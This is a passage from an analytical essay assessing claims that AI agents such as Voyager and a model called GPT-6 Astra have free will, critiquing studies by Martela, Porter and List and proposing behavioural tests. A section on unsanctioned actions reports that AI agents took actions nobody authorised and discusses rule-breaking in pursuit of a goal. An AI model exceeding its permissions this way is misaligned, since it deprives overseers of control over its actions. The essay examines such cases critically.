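Martela claims that his explanation is the only viable one, which is much stronger than claiming that it is useful. A description of every circuit would not help anyone predict Voyager's next task. A description of the harness predicts that Voyager will give up after four failures, but not what it will try next. A third explanation, that Voyager mostly recalls Minecraft guides, is more plausible. GPT-4's training text presumably included many such guides, and a system relying on them would also go from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond ones.

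Some of Voyager's mistakes fit this explanation. It proposed making a copper sword, which the game didn't have, and it tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. Recall alone explains less well how it recovered. When the game reported that there was no such thing as an acacia axe, Voyager rewrote its program to make a wooden axe. Starting with nothing in a new world, it also completed four new tasks, such as making a compass, in all three attempts at each. Three other agents never completed any of them. But although Voyager's library had no programs for these tasks, they were probably not new to GPT-4, whose training data may well have included how to make a compass.

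An examiner could test whether Voyager is recalling or planning by changing the game's recipes so that a pickaxe needs sand instead of wood. If Voyager kept gathering wood after the first few failures, recall would be the better explanation. The examiner could also replace the overall goal with an unusual one, such as making the world as flat as possible, and see whether the proposed tasks changed to suit it. Wang and colleagues were trying to build a better player, so they had little reason to run such tests. Without these tests, Martela has shown that explaining Voyager as an agent is helpful, but has not ruled out other explanations.

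List is more cautious than Martela about what his own conditions show. He says Martela's approach is broadly consistent with his, but that he aims to provide a framework for thinking about the question, not to claim that current systems already have free will. He also wouldn't distinguish functional from physical free will, because the distinction may suggest that the functional kind is second-rate.

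Spitenik is an imaginary drone that behaves however its description says, so no experiment on it could produce an unexpected result. It can still help to test a concept. If such a drone would meet List's conditions, anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the conditions. List makes similar use of an imaginary drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Neither drone is evidence about a machine that exists. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports Martela's view that his two cases apply broadly to current agents built on language models, but only one of the two is a real system, and it dates from 2023.

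### Porter's moral dilemmas

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) relied on language models' answers. It used two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all long out of date, and is now mainly useful as an example of the method. Porter described a self-driving car that must either hit two pedestrians or go over a cliff and kill its passenger. Each model rated both outcomes on a scale from −100 to +100 and chose one. All four chose to sacrifice the passenger, but when Porter told each model that the passenger was its mother, all four chose to save her.

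Next, Porter raised the number of pedestrians until the model changed its decision, then repeated this with friends watching and pleading. OpenAI's o1-preview gave up its mother for three pedestrians, or for five with the friends present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 20 pedestrians, or for 500 with the friends present. Finally, Porter asked the models to look for inconsistencies in their decisions and to reflect on any cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their values. All four found inconsistencies, and three disagreed with some of their earlier decisions. Porter concluded that all four had experienced cognitive dissonance, and that the study was compelling evidence for key features of compatibilist free will.

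The evidence of discomfort is the models' answers when Porter asked about it, so the gaming problem applies. The situation was also hypothetical, since the models had no mothers and no car moved.

The ratings are another reason to doubt that stable values guided the models' choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first rated the deaths of the two pedestrians at −80, but rated them at +20 when the alternative was its mother's death. A worse alternative may make two deaths preferable, but it doesn't make them good. Other models gave ratings of −105, −150 and −175 on a scale that stopped at −100.

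Porter's hypothesis was also too easy to confirm. It would have been false if the models' decisions had stayed the same whatever changed in the story, but a language model's answer depends on its prompt, so some change was very likely. Porter did not report changing an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the car, to see whether that affected the answers too. When the models gave in to their friends and later said they shouldn't have, Porter took this admission as a sign that they respond to reasons, but a model that had ignored the friends from the start might have looked more principled.

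Every model in the study eventually chose to sacrifice its mother as the number of pedestrians rose. This is weak evidence that the models could recognise the number of lives as a reason, which Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity. To learn about reactivity, Porter would have had to give the models tasks to carry out.

Porter also rates a smart thermostat, a language model, a dog and a human on several capacities, though only language models took the test. The language model and the human both score "high" on responding to reasons, and the dog scores "medium".

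### Four cases side by side

A fuller assessment should rely on behaviour wherever it can and identify what nobody has tested. The table below does this for a thermostat, digger wasps, a competent adult and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra is a good choice for the language-model agent because both OpenAI and ARC Prize have published results for it. The table assesses the model together with its harness while it plays the ARC-AGI-3 games. In Astra's column, "shown" means published results support the entry, "disputed" means people can reasonably read the same results differently, and "untested" means those results don't include a suitable test.

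| | Thermostat | Digger wasps | Competent adult | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Only the temperature its owner sets | Stocking the burrow, though nobody made the prey worthless | Usually stops working for a reward that becomes a loss | Disputed: it wins, but the task may supply the goal |
| Options | On or off, with no comparison | Inspect again or pull the prey in | Several, which she can compare | Disputed: it has many moves, but may not compare them |
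| Control | A reading switches the heating | One inspection affects how much food she brings | Information and motives change what she does | Untested: nobody edited its plans |
| Response to reasons | Temperature only | A few, such as an empty nest | Many, though less reliably in a hurry | Untested: the games offer only winning |
| Manner of failure | Heats a room with the window open | Some repeat a routine, others break out | Sticks to a familiar method, but a hint often helps | Shown: it does much worse when its reasoning is not kept |
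| Strength of evidence | Strong, because engineers know the mechanism | Moderate for flexibility, weak for goals | Strong for goals, limited for inner causes | Shown for new games, mostly untested for the rest |

The thermostat fails on control because its temperature reading isn't an intention, a belief or a desire. Both of List's conditionals are still true of the reading: if it had not been low, the heating would have stayed off, and if it had been low on some other evening, the heating would have come on. An examiner who checks control before establishing agency will therefore pass almost any working switch.

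A weakness of the wasp column is that it combines several species, and no single wasp has shown everything in it. Brockmann's wasps supplied the evidence about breaking out of a routine, while a different kind of wasp adjusted the food to what she found in the nest.

The adult's results in the table are a check on the method as much as on her. If they had shown no goals or control, the examiner should have suspected that the tests were faulty. But there is less evidence about the internal causes of her behavior than there is for machines whose internal states engineers can edit.

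An examiner could fill the gap in Astra's column with little effort. Suppose that, under the standard harness, Astra carries forward a note that the blue tile opens the gate. The examiner could change "blue" to "red" and see whether Astra goes to the red tile. If it does, and then corrects the note when the gate stays shut, she has evidence that a stored belief guides its moves and that the results of its moves can change the belief. She would also need to edit an irrelevant note for comparison.

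The entry on reasons would need tasks other than these games. OpenAI says that Astra never exceeded its permissions in one of the company's tests. This is relevant, but it doesn't show why Astra stayed within them. Astra may have recognised a reason to stop, or training may have made it avoid anything that looked like a forbidden action. The result also comes from a developer testing its own model, and Astra may behave differently elsewhere.

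### What unsanctioned actions show

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorized. Anyone who agrees with Noë that to think is to resist may be especially inclined to see this as the first sign of machines with wills of their own.

But a system can act against people's wishes in several ways. A thermostat with a stuck switch heats the house all night after its owner has turned it down. If a warehouse robot's map doesn't mark a door as closed to robots, the robot may drive through it. Another robot may go through the same door because its supervisor told it to deliver a shelf as fast as possible and it found a short cut. This last robot is competently pursuing the goal it was given, and only its route is unauthorised.

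A robot that represented the rule, compared it with some other goal and went through anyway would be more interesting, because it would have used the rule in choosing. To identify such a case, the examiner needs to know what the robot detected and whether it would have acted differently if the rule or the goal had been different. She would ask the same questions about a robot that stayed outside. Knowing that a robot disobeyed doesn't answer them, because freedom depends on how the system came to act, not on whether the action went against other people's wishes.

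Obedience doesn't show a lack of freedom either. A nurse who follows a doctor's instructions all day may agree with every one of them. If examiners counted disobedience as proof of freedom, they would underrate the freedom of reliable people.

### The same evidence under different accounts

The entries above don't add up to a single verdict, because each account of free will asks for different ones.

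| Account | Thermostat | Digger wasps | Competent adult | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List: goals, options and control | No | Open | Yes | Open |
| McCarthy: comparing consequences | No | Probably not | Yes | Probably, to some degree |
| Fischer and Ravizza: responding to reasons, with a mechanism of one's own | No | Probably not | Yes | Open on reasons, disputed on ownership |
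| Frankfurt: endorsing one's desires | No | Probably not | Yes | Disputed |
| Kane: undetermined choices that form character | No | Probably not | Unknown | Probably not |
| Farnsworth: a self-made self and levels of choice | No | Open | Yes | No |
| Scepticism | No | No | No | No |

New experiments could change Astra's result in the first three rows. Editing Astra's notes would help show whether it meets List's condition of control. Astra's result in McCarthy's row is "probably" because it writes plans, and a record of it rejecting one plan for a better one would strengthen the case. A series of matched changes, such as adding a good reason to leave a game unfinished or an equally noticeable detail that is no reason to, would help show whether Astra fits Fischer and Ravizza's account, but would not settle whether the mechanism was Astra's own.

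On Farnsworth's account, Astra could play every game perfectly and still fail, because people built it and maintain the computers it runs on. The wasp does better than Astra on this account but worse on McCarthy's. Keshet would also reject Astra whatever its scores, because he thinks a language model's output has only borrowed meaning. Someone who accepts Farnsworth's or Keshet's view should say so at the start and not present Astra's failures in games as the reason for rejecting it.

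*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) says that language models comfortably count as agents if agency depends only on how a system's inputs, internal states and outputs are related. But it concludes that they are not autonomous agents, because it also considers what kind of process produces their behaviour.

The scepticism row doesn't distinguish machines from people, and in Kane's row even the adult is unknown, for the reason Hadley gives. Neither table answers the question for people who think free will requires consciousness, because none of the entries measures experience.

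*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture is capable of that process. This distinction helps in wording a verdict, because good evidence of agency in one set of games is evidence only that the process took place in those games. The same model might not be capable of it with a different harness.

### Common errors and how to spot them

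The wording of an assessment often reveals errors, such as losing track of which candidate is being tested. The headline of The Debrief's *Does 'Minecraft' Have Free Will?* names the game as the candidate, but the article then calls Voyager the game's agent. Minecraft is only the environment in which Voyager acts, and Wang and colleagues built Voyager separately. A subtler version of this error is to credit "the model" with behavior that comes from its memory or a written rule, such as giving up after four failures. A reader can check for this error by seeing whether the sentences keep the same subject from the method to the conclusion.

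Another error is to state the criterion backwards. ZME Science quotes Martela as saying that something has free will if we can explain its behaviour without assuming that it does. Applying that rule to a thermostat exposes the mistake, because the thermostat would count as free. The quoted version was presumably a slip, since in the next sentence he correctly says that we must need the assumption to explain the behaviour.

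Assessors may also find in a system's answers what they put in the prompts. If the prompt contains the goal, or the question contains the phrase "cognitive dissonance", finding it again in the system's answer is weak evidence. Quoting the answers at length but not the prompts is a sign of this problem. Another sign is that every change the assessor made had an effect, which usually means that nobody tried a change that should have had none.

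Readers of a table can easily miss that a rating isn't based on measurements. Porter's "medium" for dogs looks just like the "high" for language models, though no dogs were tested. Readers should ask what each rating is based on, including the ratings for people, which assessors often base on their opinion of themselves.

Some reports claim more than their evidence supports. Their method sections name one model and one year, but their conclusions are about "AI" in general. Others move from claims about free will to claims about blame. Aalto University says that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, although Martela adds that free will is not sufficient for responsibility. He is clearer in his interview, where he says that if a dog attacks a child, people blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible. He thinks a drone's developer likewise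 carries the main responsibility.

Sceptical assessors also make mistakes. They may go from "there is no evidence that it can" to "it cannot", which counts an untested ability as a failure. They may also raise the pass mark after a success, so a reader should check whether the report gives the original pass mark.
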